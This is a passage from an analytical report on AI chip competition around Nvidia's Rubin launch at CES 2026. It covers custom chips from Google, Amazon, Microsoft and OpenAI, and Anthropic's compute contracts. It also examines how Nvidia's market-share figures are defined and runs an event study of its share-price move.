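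Nvidia does not expect the LPX to replace its GPUs. Dion Harris, who had briefed reporters before the CES keynote, said the company aimed to use the right processor at the right price for each part of the job. He expected cloud companies to charge more for tokens generated quickly. Huang has said he would give Groq chips about a quarter of the data-center space used for coding.

The price suggests that Nvidia took specialised inference chips seriously at the time of CES. A month earlier, it had publicly argued against Google that one versatile platform could do everything. Rivals were also pursuing very fast answers. AMD said in 2026 that it would combine its racks with chips from Cerebras, another start-up, which already powered a fast mode at OpenAI. In December Amazon announced Trainium3SR, a low-latency version of its own accelerator. *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon*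 (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) described it as Amazon's entry into the field.

### Google becomes a chip seller

In July 2026, Google started selling TPUs for customers to install at their own sites, though it was still keeping most of its chips (Ghoshal, 2026, *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*). In October, Oracle became the first large rival cloud to say it would offer them, starting in 2027. The same week, The Information reported that OpenAI, the laboratory that competes most directly with Google, planned to buy TPUs. Parekh noted that OpenAI was advertising for an engineer to lead the work of running its best models on them.

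Google has not said how much it earns from these sales. Its cloud revenue doubled to $30.7 billion in the third quarter, and TPU systems were "a meaningful contributor" to the growth, according to *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU 'Extraordinary Demand'* (Haranas, 2026). Thomas Kurian, who heads Google's cloud business, said it had more than 100 significant TPU customers, but that its ordinary cloud platform brought in the vast majority of revenue. If hardware sales were a tenth of the total, they would be about $3 billion, or roughly 3% of Nvidia's data-center revenue for about the same period.

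Forecasts for the next two years are far higher. Morgan Stanley expects direct TPU sales of $84 billion in 2027 and $108 billion in 2028, according to the Korean report *TPU 사업, 경쟁사 2배"⋯구글클라우드, AI 칩 사업 키운다* (정, 2026). Another analyst, cited by Parekh, expects $138 billion in 2028. The forecast in *Google TPU Volume Could Triple to 8.8 Million by 2027* (Duprey, 2026) is for the number of chips and includes those Google keeps. On Morgan Stanley's figure, Google would sell less in all of 2027 than Nvidia did in one quarter of 2026. But it would sell more than AMD's own growth forecast implies for all of AMD's data-center products, which could make Google, an Nvidia customer, Nvidia's largest rival in chip sales.

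Kurian told a conference in September that TPUs offered 2.7 times the performance per dollar in training and 80% more in inference. The Korean report doesn't give the baseline. Google has usually compared its new TPUs with its previous ones, much as Nvidia compared Rubin with Blackwell, so these figures don't necessarily show a lead over Nvidia.

### Anthropic's contracts

Anthropic is the clearest case of an outside company building its business on custom chips. In April 2026 it added about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity starting in 2027, on top of the gigawatt due in 2026, and called this its "most significant compute commitment to date". Its prospectus, published in October, gives the dollar amounts. The table uses the minimum commitments to three cloud providers reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), which covers an amended version of the filing.

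| Supplier | Amount | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Google | at least $121.3 billion | into 2033, due even if Anthropic uses less |
| Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | into 2036, due even if Anthropic uses less |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | into 2033, due even if Anthropic uses less |
| SpaceX (Nvidia chips) | up to $120.5 billion | into 2029, but either side can cancel from early 2027 with 90 days' notice |
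| Google and others (TPUs) | $125–150 billion, estimated | for delivery from 2028 to 2031 |

Anthropic has also signed five-year equipment leases. Forlini puts the payments at $125.2 billion before interest, while Parekh gives $161.2 billion for leases of TPU systems through Broadcom. Interest may explain the difference. Parekh adds the leases, the earlier Google minimum of $114.5 billion and the estimate for 2028 to 2031 to get roughly $400 billion of TPU-related spending. That total overstates firm TPU orders, because the filing doesn't say how much of the Google contract is for TPUs, and the payments from 2028 depend on how much capacity arrives and at what price.

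Anthropic must meet its minimum commitments to Google by 2033 and to Amazon by 2036 even if it doesn't need the machines, but it can leave its largest Nvidia-based contract within months. If demand for Claude fell short of expectations, Anthropic would probably cut its Nvidia capacity first.

Anthropic's suppliers are also lending it money. Broadcom will provide up to $42 billion to help it lease the chips, according to KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*. Epoch AI, a research institute, traced about $35 billion of debt raised to buy an earlier batch of TPU systems, totaling just over a gigawatt. Broadcom would help cover much of that debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Amazon has offered up to $15 billion, which Anthropic can draw in stages as it meets milestones for computing capacity. This financing, like AMD's shares for OpenAI, makes Anthropic's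 orders weaker evidence that the chips alone are the better deal.

### Trainium, Maia and OpenAI's chip

By the summer of 2026, Amazon's custom chips, including its ordinary processors as well as Trainium, were bringing in more than $25 billion a year, and sales were at least doubling annually. *AWS chip business passes US$25 billion run rate* (Chen, 2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also saw a "real chance" of selling Trainium to data centers that Amazon doesn't run. By October Amazon had decided to do so, and *Amazon 3Q26 earnings call* (Chen, 2026) linked the decision to the availability of manufacturing capacity at TSMC.

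Amazon is still testing Trainium in other companies' data centers and plans to sell complete systems to outside buyers from late 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Tests Trainium in Third-Party Data Centers*. Kurian has said that Google's TPU business is more than twice the size of the next hyperscaler's. If he was comparing it with Amazon's $25 billion, Google's would exceed $50 billion a year, most of it from rented capacity, but the two companies don't publish figures on the same basis.

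Microsoft announced its third accelerator, Maia 300, in October 2026. It plans to install several gigawatts of Maia chips from 2027 and make them the main system for inference in its own products, according to InfoQ's *Microsoft Commits Maia to Multi-Gigawatt Inference, and Its Efficiency Metric Draws Questions* (2026). If Maia chips use about as much power as Rubin GPUs, two gigawatts would power about 800,000 of them, six times the most cautious break-even figure in the earlier example. Reuters' *Microsoft Plans Huge Deployment Of Its Own AI Chips* (2026) gave cost savings as a motive. InfoQ noted that engineers had questioned Microsoft's advertised tokens per watt. Borkar and Dighe's own account of the design, *Deep dive into Azure Maia 300 architecture* (2026), illustrated the chip with a photograph of a prototype, so its performance in regular use is still unknown.

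OpenAI presented its first chip, the inference-only Jalapeño, on 24 June 2026. It said that early tests showed "substantially better" performance per watt than the best existing chips, without naming them. It also said that it had gone from design to production in nine months with the help of its own AI models. The nine months can't include all the preparation, since OpenAI and Broadcom said in October 2025 that they had already been working together for 18 months. But if AI does make chip design much faster, it weakens one of Nvidia's main protections, because a chip that takes nine months instead of three years has to outperform the GPU that Nvidia is about to release, rather than one it has not yet described.

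OpenAI planned to install the first Jalapeño chips by the end of 2026 and to expand to gigawatts over several generations. In September it also disclosed a chip partnership with Samsung. *OpenAI Picked Broadcom for Its First Custom AI Chip* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that Broadcom's shares fell on the news, although it was unclear whether Samsung had taken any of Broadcom's work.

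## What the 80% market share figure measures

The reports that presented Rubin as a response to competition also described Nvidia as facing rather little of it. AFP's article, published in Malay Mail as *Six chips to rule them all* (2026), estimated Nvidia's share of the global market for AI data-center chips at 80%, and Nusca gave the same figure in Fortune. Neither article named a source or specified whether the figure was a share of money, chips or computing power. Other publications put Nvidia's share at about 90% in August 2026 and about 60% in November. The three figures most likely measure different things, so they don't show that Nvidia's share rose and then fell.

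### Where the figures came from

The origin of the 80% estimate is unclear. One possible source is a November 2025 item on the website Aigazine, which put Nvidia's share of chips sold for data centers and AI at more than 80%, and the combined share of Intel and AMD at less than 20%. The calculation apparently covers only those three companies and includes ordinary server processors, since it puts Nvidia's share at just 25% in early 2021. It leaves out Google's TPUs. There is no evidence that AFP or Fortune relied on the item, but a similar figure was circulating two months before CES.

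The number has also been stable. Koh (2026), in *Why is Nvidia king of the AI chip hill*, published in The Straits Times on 13 November, still put the share at around 80%, citing "industry estimates". In the meantime, Nvidia's and AMD's data-center sales had roughly doubled, and Google had begun selling TPUs for use in other companies' data centers. Journalists may be repeating a familiar figure.

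*Nvidia's Trillion-Dollar Chip Market Has Friends and Foes Closing In* (Advisor Perspectives, 2026), a Bloomberg report of 24 August, gives the 90% figure, also without naming a source. The figure appears directly after AMD's sales in a passage about Nvidia's longtime rivals, before the report discusses the hyperscalers' own chips. This placement suggests that it is a share of merchant chips, the ones any buyer can order. Three days later, Kindig wrote in *Nvidia Fiscal Q2* (2026) that some industry researchers expected Nvidia's share to fall from roughly 90% to around 70% by the end of 2026, mainly because of custom chips. If the 90% excludes custom chips and the 70% includes them, part of that fall comes from the change in definition. Kindig's investment firm owns Nvidia shares, but a forecast of lost share is unlikely to promote the stock.

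The lowest figure is easier to trace. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) reported on 13 November that Nvidia supplies about three-fifths of AI computing power. This closely matches the "over 60% of total compute" in Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. A news summary, *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026), had already included that estimate on 18 January. The November figure may therefore describe the chips that existed around the end of 2025, before Nvidia had sold any Rubin racks.

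Epoch AI estimates how many AI chips the main designers have sold or installed since 2022 and converts each chip into an equivalent number of H100s, Nvidia's leading accelerator of that year. The conversion is based on peak speed in eight-bit arithmetic, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Epoch published the estimates on 8 January, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, so they cannot have been the source for articles published on 6 January.

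### How all three can be true at once

Suppose Nvidia sells 100 units of computing power in a year at a price of 4 each, and AMD sells 10 units at 3 each. Nvidia's customers also build 50 units for themselves at a cost of 2 each. Nvidia takes in 400 and AMD 30, so Nvidia has 93% of merchant sales. If the 100 that customers spend on their own chips is included, total spending is 530 and Nvidia's share falls to 75%. Its share of computing power is lower still, at 100 of 160 units, or 62.5%.

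Epoch's estimates show the same pattern in the real market. The table adds up those estimates for the third quarter of 2024, covering chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei.

| What the share counts | Nvidia's share |
|---|---|
| Money spent on Nvidia's and AMD's chips | 94% |
| Money spent on all five companies' chips | 80% |
| Computing power | 61% |
| Number of chips | 47% |

Price accounts for most of the gap between 80% and 61%. Epoch estimates that an H100 cost $25,000 in that quarter, while Google paid Broadcom about $11,500 for TPUs with the same rated computing power.

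A count of chips is the least informative of the four, because chips differ so much in computing power. Shilov (2026), in *Google could build more AI accelerators than Nvidia sells in 2028*, reports an analyst's forecast that Google could pass Nvidia in the number of chips. Google could do this and still supply much less computing, because the average TPU that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 had the computing power of about 2.5 H100s, while a Rubin GPU has that of about nine.

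Epoch AI's totals include no cost for Amazon's older chips, and adding it would probably lower the 80% by a point or two. They also leave out the accelerators that Microsoft and Meta design. The totals may undercount Nvidia's chips too, since Epoch estimated that Nvidia had shipped about 2.5 million Blackwell GPUs by October 2025, whereas Huang's figure implied 3 million.

Peak eight-bit speed is also only a rough guide to useful work. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li compared it with a measure of how well chips run AI agents. Capacity grew 4.6 times in a year by that measure, but only 2.6 times by eight-bit speed. Rubin's largest gains are in four-bit arithmetic, which Epoch's usual measure excludes. Nvidia's chips could therefore produce well over three-fifths of AI systems' answers, though no one has published that share.

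### Which share shows competitive pressure

Merchant share is the least useful measure here because it leaves out Google, the competitor that worries Nvidia's investors most. If Google replaced every Nvidia GPU in its data centers with a TPU, Nvidia would lose billions of dollars in sales, but its merchant share would barely change.

Spending share includes custom chips and is a better guide than share of computing power to who gets the money, but it depends on Nvidia's prices as well as how much customers buy. If Nvidia in the example raised its price from 4 to 5 and still sold 100 units, its share of spending would rise from 75% to 79%. If competition forced the price down to 3, its share would fall to 70%. No customer would have switched in either case, and Nvidia's share of computing power would stay at 62.5%, so that share is the better guide to whether customers are moving their work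 elsewhere.

A worldwide average also hides large differences among buyers. By the end of 2025, Google owned computing power equal to about 5 million H100s, a quarter of the world's total, and TPUs supplied nearly 4 million of that, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Nvidia had supplied most of the computing power at each of the other American hyperscalers. By this measure, Nvidia has already lost most of Google's business, while a mid-sized cloud company may never have seriously considered another supplier. Competition affects the buyers in between, which have the engineers to switch but haven't done so on a large scale.

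All these shares count delivered chips, which customers order months or years in advance. By Voronoi's count, which uses the same kind of data, Nvidia shipped 65.5% of new computing power in the last quarter of 2025, up slightly from 61% in late 2024. This evidence suggests Nvidia was not losing share when Huang spoke at CES. The TPU and Helios orders of autumn 2025 were for machines due in 2026 and later, so if competition did hasten the announcement, Nvidia was reacting to contracts that no market share figure yet included.

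### Losing share while sales double

A company can lose share and still grow quickly if the market grows faster. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate, the 160 units in the example become 400 a year later. If Nvidia's share fell from 62.5% to 50%, it would still sell 200 units, twice as many as before.

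Nvidia can also earn more from a smaller part of a customer's data center. According to Kindig, Huang told investors in August that Nvidia takes in about $25 billion per gigawatt of Blackwell systems and about $40 billion per gigawatt of Rubin. At those rates, a customer that fills a 100-megawatt site with Blackwell pays Nvidia $2.5 billion. If the same customer gives Nvidia only 70 megawatts of its next site and fills them with Rubin, it pays $2.8 billion, which is 12% more for 30% less capacity.

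Nvidia's results for the quarter to 25 October 2026 are consistent with this, but they would also be consistent with Nvidia losing no market share. Data-center revenue rose 110% from a year earlier to $107.6 billion, including the first $20 billion from Rubin. Nvidia expects total revenue to rise from $115.8 billion to about $130 billion in the following quarter, according to Blackwood.

### What a 75% margin says about competition

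Gross margin is the part of revenue left after the cost of making the products. Nvidia's was 74.8% for the whole company in the October quarter, compared with 75.0% in the previous quarter and 73.4% a year earlier. Bloomberg put Nvidia's margin about 20 percentage points above those of its nearest rivals.

At a 75% margin, a machine that sells for $100 costs $25 to make. If competition forced Nvidia to cut all its prices by 10%, the machine would sell for $90 and the margin would fall to about 72%. A 20% cut would bring the margin below 69%. Nvidia's margin has not fallen like this, so rivals had not forced a general price cut by October, unless Nvidia's costs fell just as fast.

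Costs seem to have risen. Kindig mentions the rising price of memory, and Bloomberg reported in August that some of Nvidia's largest customers had heard that server prices would rise by more than 15% in many cases. If costs and prices both rise by 15%, the margin stays at 75%. A supplier whose customers could easily leave would have to absorb at least some of the extra cost.

The margin is much worse at revealing special treatment for a few buyers. Suppose Nvidia gave a 10% discount to customers who account for a fifth of its sales. Revenue would fall by only 2%, and the margin would drop from 75% to 74.5%. Nvidia's margin has changed by more than that over the past year for other reasons. An average like this could easily hide the discounts that SemiAnalysis thinks OpenAI won by considering TPUs.

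Financial help doesn't normally affect gross margin. According to Kindig, Nvidia had $164.5 billion of guarantees and cloud agreements outstanding by August, the largest of which was its support for OpenAI's Ohio data center. If Nvidia needs such commitments to keep customers, the cost of competition appears elsewhere in its accounts. Gross margin also doesn't reflect orders that go to a rival from the start, because it covers only what Nvidia sold.

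Scarcity also keeps Nvidia's margin high, because another buyer is waiting for any chips that a departing customer gives up. If the margin stayed at 75% after supply caught up with demand, that would be much stronger evidence that rivals can't match Nvidia's products.

### Signs of movement in late 2026

The Information's *AMD and Google Chip Away at Nvidia as Huang Exit Shakes Customers* reported in November that AMD and other smaller rivals had begun winning customers over to their chips before Huang resigned. One was Cirrascale, a cloud provider with 25 data centers. Cirrascale matters more than its size suggests because it is neither a hyperscaler with its own chip nor a laboratory that AMD has paid in shares. The article also predicted that Huang's resignation would strengthen the trend.

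Suppliers' revenues give a rough idea of how far the whole market has moved, which a few customers switching can't show. Broadcom's AI chip sales more than tripled in the year to July 2026, according to the investment site TIKR. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* gives the company's forecast for the autumn. The table compares these figures with Nvidia's and AMD's data-center revenue for roughly the same periods.

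| Quarter | Nvidia | Broadcom | AMD | Nvidia's share of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | $41.1 billion | under $5.6 billion | under $3.4 billion | at least 82% |
| Mid-2026 | $89.0 billion | $16.7 billion | $6.7 billion | 79% |
| Autumn 2026 | $107.6 billion | $21.7 billion (forecast) | $8.5 billion | 78% |

The comparison is imperfect because AMD's revenue includes ordinary server processors, Nvidia's and Broadcom's include networking, and Amazon and the Chinese companies are missing. But it suggests that Nvidia has been losing a few points of market share a year to faster-growing rivals, even as its own sales more than doubled. On this measure, its share was far from the 70% that Kindig's researchers expected by December.

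Measured by computing power, the market seems to have changed even less. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* reports that the computing power of Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. Google's share may still be no higher than at the end of 2025, when its chips made up about 22% of new computing power, according to Voronoi's figures. If the market has grown at its usual pace since then, 2 million H100 equivalents would again be about 22%. Google may have fallen behind in the first half of the year and then caught up.

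Some evidence also favors Nvidia. Chen (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition*, described Nvidia's dominance as spreading from training into inference, where competitors were expected to have their best chance. Bloomberg found that Meta, which has signed agreements with nearly every important chip supplier, had recently increased its spending on Nvidia. About a quarter of Amazon's capital spending still goes to Nvidia.

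Hindustan Times expects rivals' gains to be slow, and supply is one good reason to agree. Nvidia has commitments of more than $100 billion with its suppliers, which Kunjan Sobhani of Bloomberg Intelligence thinks will make it harder for smaller companies to get enough manufacturing capacity. Mitesh Agrawal, who runs the chip start-up Positron, told Bloomberg that a company needs a tenth of Nvidia's revenue to call itself a rival. Broadcom's AI chip revenue was above that level in the summer, at about 17% of Nvidia's total revenue, while revenue from AMD's whole data-center business was below it in the autumn, at about 7%.

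A forecast based on past sales would miss decisions that could make the market change faster. Hendi Susanto, a portfolio manager at Gabelli, said that Amazon's and Google's move into selling chips to others "came on us relatively fast". Most of the large TPU and Helios contracts are for 2027 and later, so the forecast of slow change can't be properly tested until those machines arrive.

### China

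Nvidia's market share in China is a poor measure of which chips buyers prefer because export rules distort it so much. The United States bars Nvidia from selling Blackwell and Rubin there. For several years Nvidia sold weaker versions of older chips instead, and Epoch AI estimates that these accounted for about 15% of its AI chip sales while they were legal. The last of them, the H20, went on sale in February 2024, and the US government stopped its export in April 2025.

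The H20 had only about 15% of an H100's computing power but sold for roughly half the price. In the third quarter of 2024, it made up 26% of the AI chips Nvidia sold, 14% of the revenue from them and 5% of their computing power. Counting only Nvidia and Huawei, Nvidia had about 71% of the chips in China, 65% of the spending and 48% of the computing power. Nvidia's share in China was highest by chip count, the measure that gave its lowest share worldwide. Epoch warns that its numbers for Huawei are rough, and these shares leave out smaller Chinese suppliers and smuggled chips.

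By April 2026 Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power, at least by rated speed. Much of the change came from the pause in H20 exports, which kept customers from buying that Nvidia chip, so it is weak evidence that they considered Huawei's Ascend better.

China has a small effect on the worldwide figures. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, less than any one of the top American hyperscalers. Huawei supplied about 3% of new capacity in the last quarter of 2025, and leaving it out would raise Nvidia's share only from 65.5% to 67.5%. The 5% excludes both computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad and smuggled chips, which one estimate put at more than 100,000 in 2024. Nvidia would have counted the smuggled chips as sales to other countries. US authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based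 company, helped buyers get around export rules.

Huawei could still reduce Nvidia's worldwide share without winning any customers that are free to buy Rubin. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, Koh reports. Orders like this would be evidence of direct competition only if Huawei won them abroad. A Huawei official said in September that the company wants its next flagship chip, the Ascend 960DT, to run every AI model "in China and beyond".

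## Why Nvidia's share price barely moved

A share price depends on what investors expect a company to earn, so it can respond to news sooner than market share, which counts only chips that customers have already received. If the early unveiling of Rubin had greatly changed Nvidia's prospects against its rivals, the share price could have reflected it the next morning. The shares ended 6 January about 0.4% lower, which is well within Nvidia's normal daily variation, and investors had already heard most of the news.

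### Up, flat and down on the same day

Nvidia's shares closed at $188.12 on 5 January, down 0.39%, according to *Stock Market Update* (2026) from the news service Briefing.com. Huang's keynote came after the close, so the fall was not a response to it. At 9:25 p.m. New York time, Malik (2026) reported in *Nvidia Launches Highly Anticipated Blackwell Successor* that the shares were flat in evening electronic trading.

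Nvidia's shares opened higher on Tuesday. The Bloomberg report republished by Advisor Perspectives shows them up 2% at $191.86, but they had lost nearly all of that gain by mid-session, according to Invezz's *Why Nvidia stock is seesawing after Huang's CES speech*. The next edition of *Stock Market Update* gives a closing price of $187.28.

| Time | Price | Change from Monday's close |
|---|---|---|
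| Monday evening | about $188 | flat |
| Tuesday, early high | $191.86 | up 2.0% |
| Tuesday, mid-session | about $188 | up 0.1% |
| Tuesday, close | $187.28 | down 0.4% |

Reports that the shares "rose", "held steady" or "fell" could therefore all have been accurate when they were written. The 2% rise is the most likely to mislead a later reader, because the Bloomberg report gives the price without a time. Reports of the fall at the close also differ slightly. The Daily Upside's *Does Anyone Care About Nvidia’s CES Breakthroughs?* puts it at 0.4%, and the Associated Press report in Newsday (2026) at 0.5%. A drop of 84 cents from $188.12 is 0.447%, which rounds to 0.4%, but a drop of 85 cents would round to 0.5%.

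### Bigger moves in other companies' shares

Other companies' shares moved much more that day.

| Company | Business | Change on 6 January |
|---|---|---|
| Sandisk | flash memory | up 27.6% |
| Western Digital | hard drives | up 16.8% |
| Seagate | hard drives | up 14.0% |
| Micron | memory chips | up 10.0% |
| Trane | cooling | down 2.5% |
| AMD | processors and accelerators | down 3.1% |
| Johnson Controls | cooling | down 6.2% |
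| Modine | cooling | down 7.5% |

The Star's *Chip stocks jump on AI optimism, Dow ends at record high* (2026) attributed the rise in memory and storage shares to the new layer of storage that Huang had described for long AI conversations. He said in the keynote that it would add 16 terabytes for each GPU (Rev, *NVIDIA at CES 2026*), which comes to more than a petabyte for a rack of 72. Later that day, he told analysts that this kind of storage was "a completely unserved market today", according to MarketBeat's *Why SanDisk Just Had One of the Biggest Days in Its History*.

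This explains Sandisk's rise better than Western Digital's or Seagate's, because the new layer uses solid-state drives, which contain the flash memory Sandisk makes, while the other two companies make hard drives. Briefing.com instead attributed the whole group's strength to already high demand for memory and a sharply raised sales forecast from Microchip, which makes simpler chips.

The cooling companies' shares fell because Huang said that water could enter a Rubin rack at 45°C and that "no water chillers are necessary". Water at 45°C is hotter than the outside air almost everywhere, so fans and radiators can cool it without a chiller, which is a large refrigeration machine. Modine fell as much as 21% before recovering most of the loss, according to Bloomberg's *Data-Center Cooling Stocks Sink After Nvidia CEO’s CES Talk* (2026).

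But Huang had also said that the water was "the same temperature" as before. His point was that Rubin could use it despite needing twice as much power as the previous rack. Investors were therefore selling partly because of something that was already true of Blackwell. Johnson Controls' shares had barely recovered by Thursday, when they closed just above Tuesday's low, according to ACHR News, a trade publication for the cooling industry.

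AMD closed at $214.35, according to Ad Hoc News' *AMD Shares Retreat Following Major AI Portfolio Reveal* (2026), which cited concerns about the company's valuation. Invezz (2026) pointed to investors taking profits after a long rise, and to automatic selling when the shares dropped below their 50-day average of about $227. The automatic selling doesn't fit the prices, because AMD was already below that average before the selling began, having closed at about $221 on Monday.

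Intel's shares rose 6.5% a day later, on 7 January, to $42.63. The Motley Fool's *Stock Market Today, Jan. 7* (2026) attributed the rise to enthusiasm about Intel's Panther Lake laptop chips and 18A process.

### An event study of 6 January

A share can fall because of news about the company or because the whole market is falling. Economists use an event study to separate the two. They first estimate how the share usually moves with the market, then subtract the return this relationship predicts from the actual one. The remainder is the abnormal return:

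*AR* = *R* − (*α* + *β* × *M*)

Here *R* is the share's return on the day and *M* is the market's. *β* is how many percentage points the share typically moves when the market moves by one percentage point. *α* is the share's average return on a day when the market is flat, which is usually small enough to ignore over a single day. Researchers normally estimate *α* and *β* from several months of returns before the event.

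The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose from 6,902.04 to 6,944.82 on 6 January, so *M* was 0.62%. Estimates of Nvidia's *β* depend on the period, so the table uses three values.

| *β* | Predicted return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +0.62% | −0.45% | −1.07% |
| 1.5 | +0.93% | −0.45% | −1.38% |
| 2.0 | +1.24% | −0.45% | −1.69% |

Nvidia therefore did somewhat worse than the small fall in its share price suggests. In the middle case, its return was about 1.4 percentage points below the predicted return, which is more than $60 billion at its market value of roughly $4.6 trillion.

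Nvidia's shares often move as much as they did on 6 January. Stock Analysis' *NVIDIA Corporation (NVDA)* lists daily prices for 50 trading days between late August and the end of October 2025, and on 37 of them the price changed by more. The standard deviation of those changes, a measure of their typical size, is about 2.1%. yennj12's *NVIDIA Corporation (NVDA)* gives an annual figure of 36.66% for the year to August 2026, which is about 2.3% a day when divided by the square root of 252, the number of trading days in a year.

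Some of this variation comes from the market as a whole, so the standard deviation of Nvidia's abnormal returns is probably nearer 2%. By the usual statistical standard, researchers would rule out chance only if an abnormal return were about twice that, or 4%. Abnormal returns at least as large as the 1.4% shortfall, in either direction, should occur on about half of all ordinary days.

Four percent of Nvidia's market value was about $180 billion, so the CES announcement could have added or removed $100 billion and the test result would still look like chance.

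Nvidia trailed the PHLX chip index, which rose 2.75% that day, by about 3.2 percentage points. But the index includes Micron, which rose partly because of Huang's remarks about storage, so it is a poor guide to how chip stocks would have moved without the event.

The calculation also cannot isolate the effect of Rubin, because Huang presented software for self-driving cars too, and investors responded to it. Tesla, which sells a competing system, fell 4.1%, while Hesai, a maker of laser sensors that was to work with Nvidia, rose 10.5%.

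### Why the news did not lift the shares

Investors already knew that Nvidia planned to deliver Rubin in the second half of 2026. *Wall Street's key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's speech* (Kawa) collected analysts' first reactions. Joseph Moore of Morgan Stanley found "no major surprises" and thought the obvious objection was that Rubin's specifications and schedule had not changed. Analysts had also already forecast large sales, expecting an average of $306.5 billion in data-center revenue for the financial year ending January 2027, according to *Nvidia at CES 2026* (Otto, 2026).

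Much of the good news about sales came out on 28 October 2025, when Huang said in Washington that Nvidia's latest chips were on track to bring in half a trillion dollars, as Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Downplays AI Bubble Fears as He Enlists New Partners* (2025) reported. The figure covered cumulative revenue from Blackwell and Rubin through 2026 and assumed sales of 20 million GPUs, according to CRN's *7 Big Nvidia Products, Partnerships And Takeaways From GTC DC 2025* (2025). Nvidia's shares rose 5.0% that day and 3.0% the next, to a record close of $207.04. Huang also announced several partnerships at the event, so the sales outlook may not explain the whole rise. But investors were already paying more for Rubin's expected sales ten weeks before CES.

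On 6 January, Kress told a JPMorgan event that the $500 billion outlook "has definitely gotten larger". Finviz linked the increase to full-year orders for Rubin. But Kress gave no new total, which left analysts with little to put into their forecasts. Huang gave one at GTC in March, when he said he saw at least $1 trillion of revenue from 2025 through 2027, according to NVIDIA. The shares were up 4.8% during the session but closed only 1.6% higher, according to prices from Stock Alarm.

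*Jensen Huang's Nvidia CES Key Note Disappoints Gene Munster* (Malik, 2026) reported a different complaint from Munster, a technology investor at Deepwater Asset Management, who was "disappointed there was no direct commentary on demand" in the CES keynote. Munster still expected Nvidia's revenue to grow by at least 65% in 2026 and advised investors not to read anything into the omission.

The missing comment might explain why the shares were flat on Monday evening, but it does not explain Tuesday's fall well. By the time the shares slipped below Monday's close, investors had the reassurance about demand that Munster had found lacking. Huang had told reporters that "demand is really high", and Quartr's *NVIDIA (NVDA) CES Financial Analyst Q&A summary* (2026) records that analysts heard the same in their session with Nvidia's executives.

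Investors also had reassurance about the schedule. Harlan Sur of JPMorgan thought Huang's statement about full production should be "putting to rest recent concerns about potential delays". That should have helped the shares, but perhaps only slightly. For example, if investors had seen a one-in-five chance of a delay that would cut Nvidia's value by 3%, they would have marked the shares down by 0.6%, so removing all doubt would have raised the price by only about that much. Not everyone took the statement to mean the schedule had changed, either. Elon Musk wrote after the keynote that the hardware would take another nine months or so to work at scale.

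Investors may also have still been worried about rivals, and news that Rubin was on schedule would not have eased that worry. Nvidia's shares were still about 9% below their October record, and Moore mentioned "competitive noise" about Google's TPUs. Sur thought Nvidia's argument for its GPUs had some merit, but that custom chips were still gaining share because they saved hyperscalers money.

Still, the two could have cancelled out on 6 January only if something made investors more worried about rivals that day. AMD's presentation of Helios is the obvious candidate, since it came the same evening as Huang's. But if Helios had persuaded investors that AMD would take Nvidia's customers, AMD's shares should have risen, and they fell much more than Nvidia's. Rubin might have hurt AMD, or AMD's keynote might have disappointed investors. The two talks were too close together to tell which from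 daily prices.

The Daily Upside described "a market rotation", in which investors move money from recent winners into other shares. Some evidence supports this, as about three-quarters of the companies in the S&P 500 rose, while Apple fell 1.8% and Alphabet 0.9%. But a fund that holds the largest growth companies gained 0.3%, half as much as the S&P 500, so rotation explains at most a small part of Nvidia's shortfall.

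The best explanation for the lack of a large rise is that the news was old. The small fall may not need an explanation, since it can't be distinguished from chance in the event study. The cooling companies suggest that old news can sometimes move prices, but far more analysts study Nvidia's product schedule than the temperature of its cooling water.

### The larger fall after CES 2025

Nvidia's shares did much worse after Huang's previous CES keynote, on the evening of 6 January 2025, falling 6.2% the next day from $149.43 to $140.14 (StatMuse, *nvidia stock price on in january 2025*, 2025). *Nvidia shares slide after hitting a record following new AI chip debut* (Teng, 2025) described a broad sell-off in technology shares. The S&P 500 lost about 1.1%, so with a *β* of 1.5 the abnormal return was about −4.5%.

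That would pass the 4% test, but Nvidia's shares were moving more widely at the time. Four of the seven daily changes calculable from StatMuse's prices were about 3% or more. The shares had also risen 3.4% to a record close on the day of the keynote, as investors bought before Huang spoke. From the close before that rise, they were down only 3.0%.

In 2026 the shares slipped 0.4% on the day of the keynote, so there was no last-minute rise to reverse. The comparison with 2025 is also a reason not to judge Nvidia's products by the market's first response, because the shares gained about 39% that year despite a bad start.

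### What the price could reveal about competition

Nvidia chose to present Rubin at CES before it could know how investors would respond, so the share price movement is poor evidence of its reasons. If Huang wanted to calm investors who feared a delay, a flat price might mean that he failed or that he prevented a fall. The shares could also have closed at the same price if he simply needed material for his keynote.

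The flat share price is also a poor measure of how strong Nvidia's rivals were. Investors had known about the large TPU and Helios orders for weeks, so Monday's closing price of $188.12 already reflected their worries. Tuesday's change could reflect only what they learned after that close.

The announcement could have worked as a competitive move without visibly affecting the shares. The higher of the earlier rough estimates was that announcing ten weeks early might have won Nvidia $2 billion in orders. At a gross margin of 73%, that is about $1.5 billion before other costs and tax, or 0.03% of the company's value. This is about 6 cents a share, which would be hard to detect on 6 January, when the price fell by more than $4.50 between its early high and the close.

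## Yearly chip releases and the value of older chips

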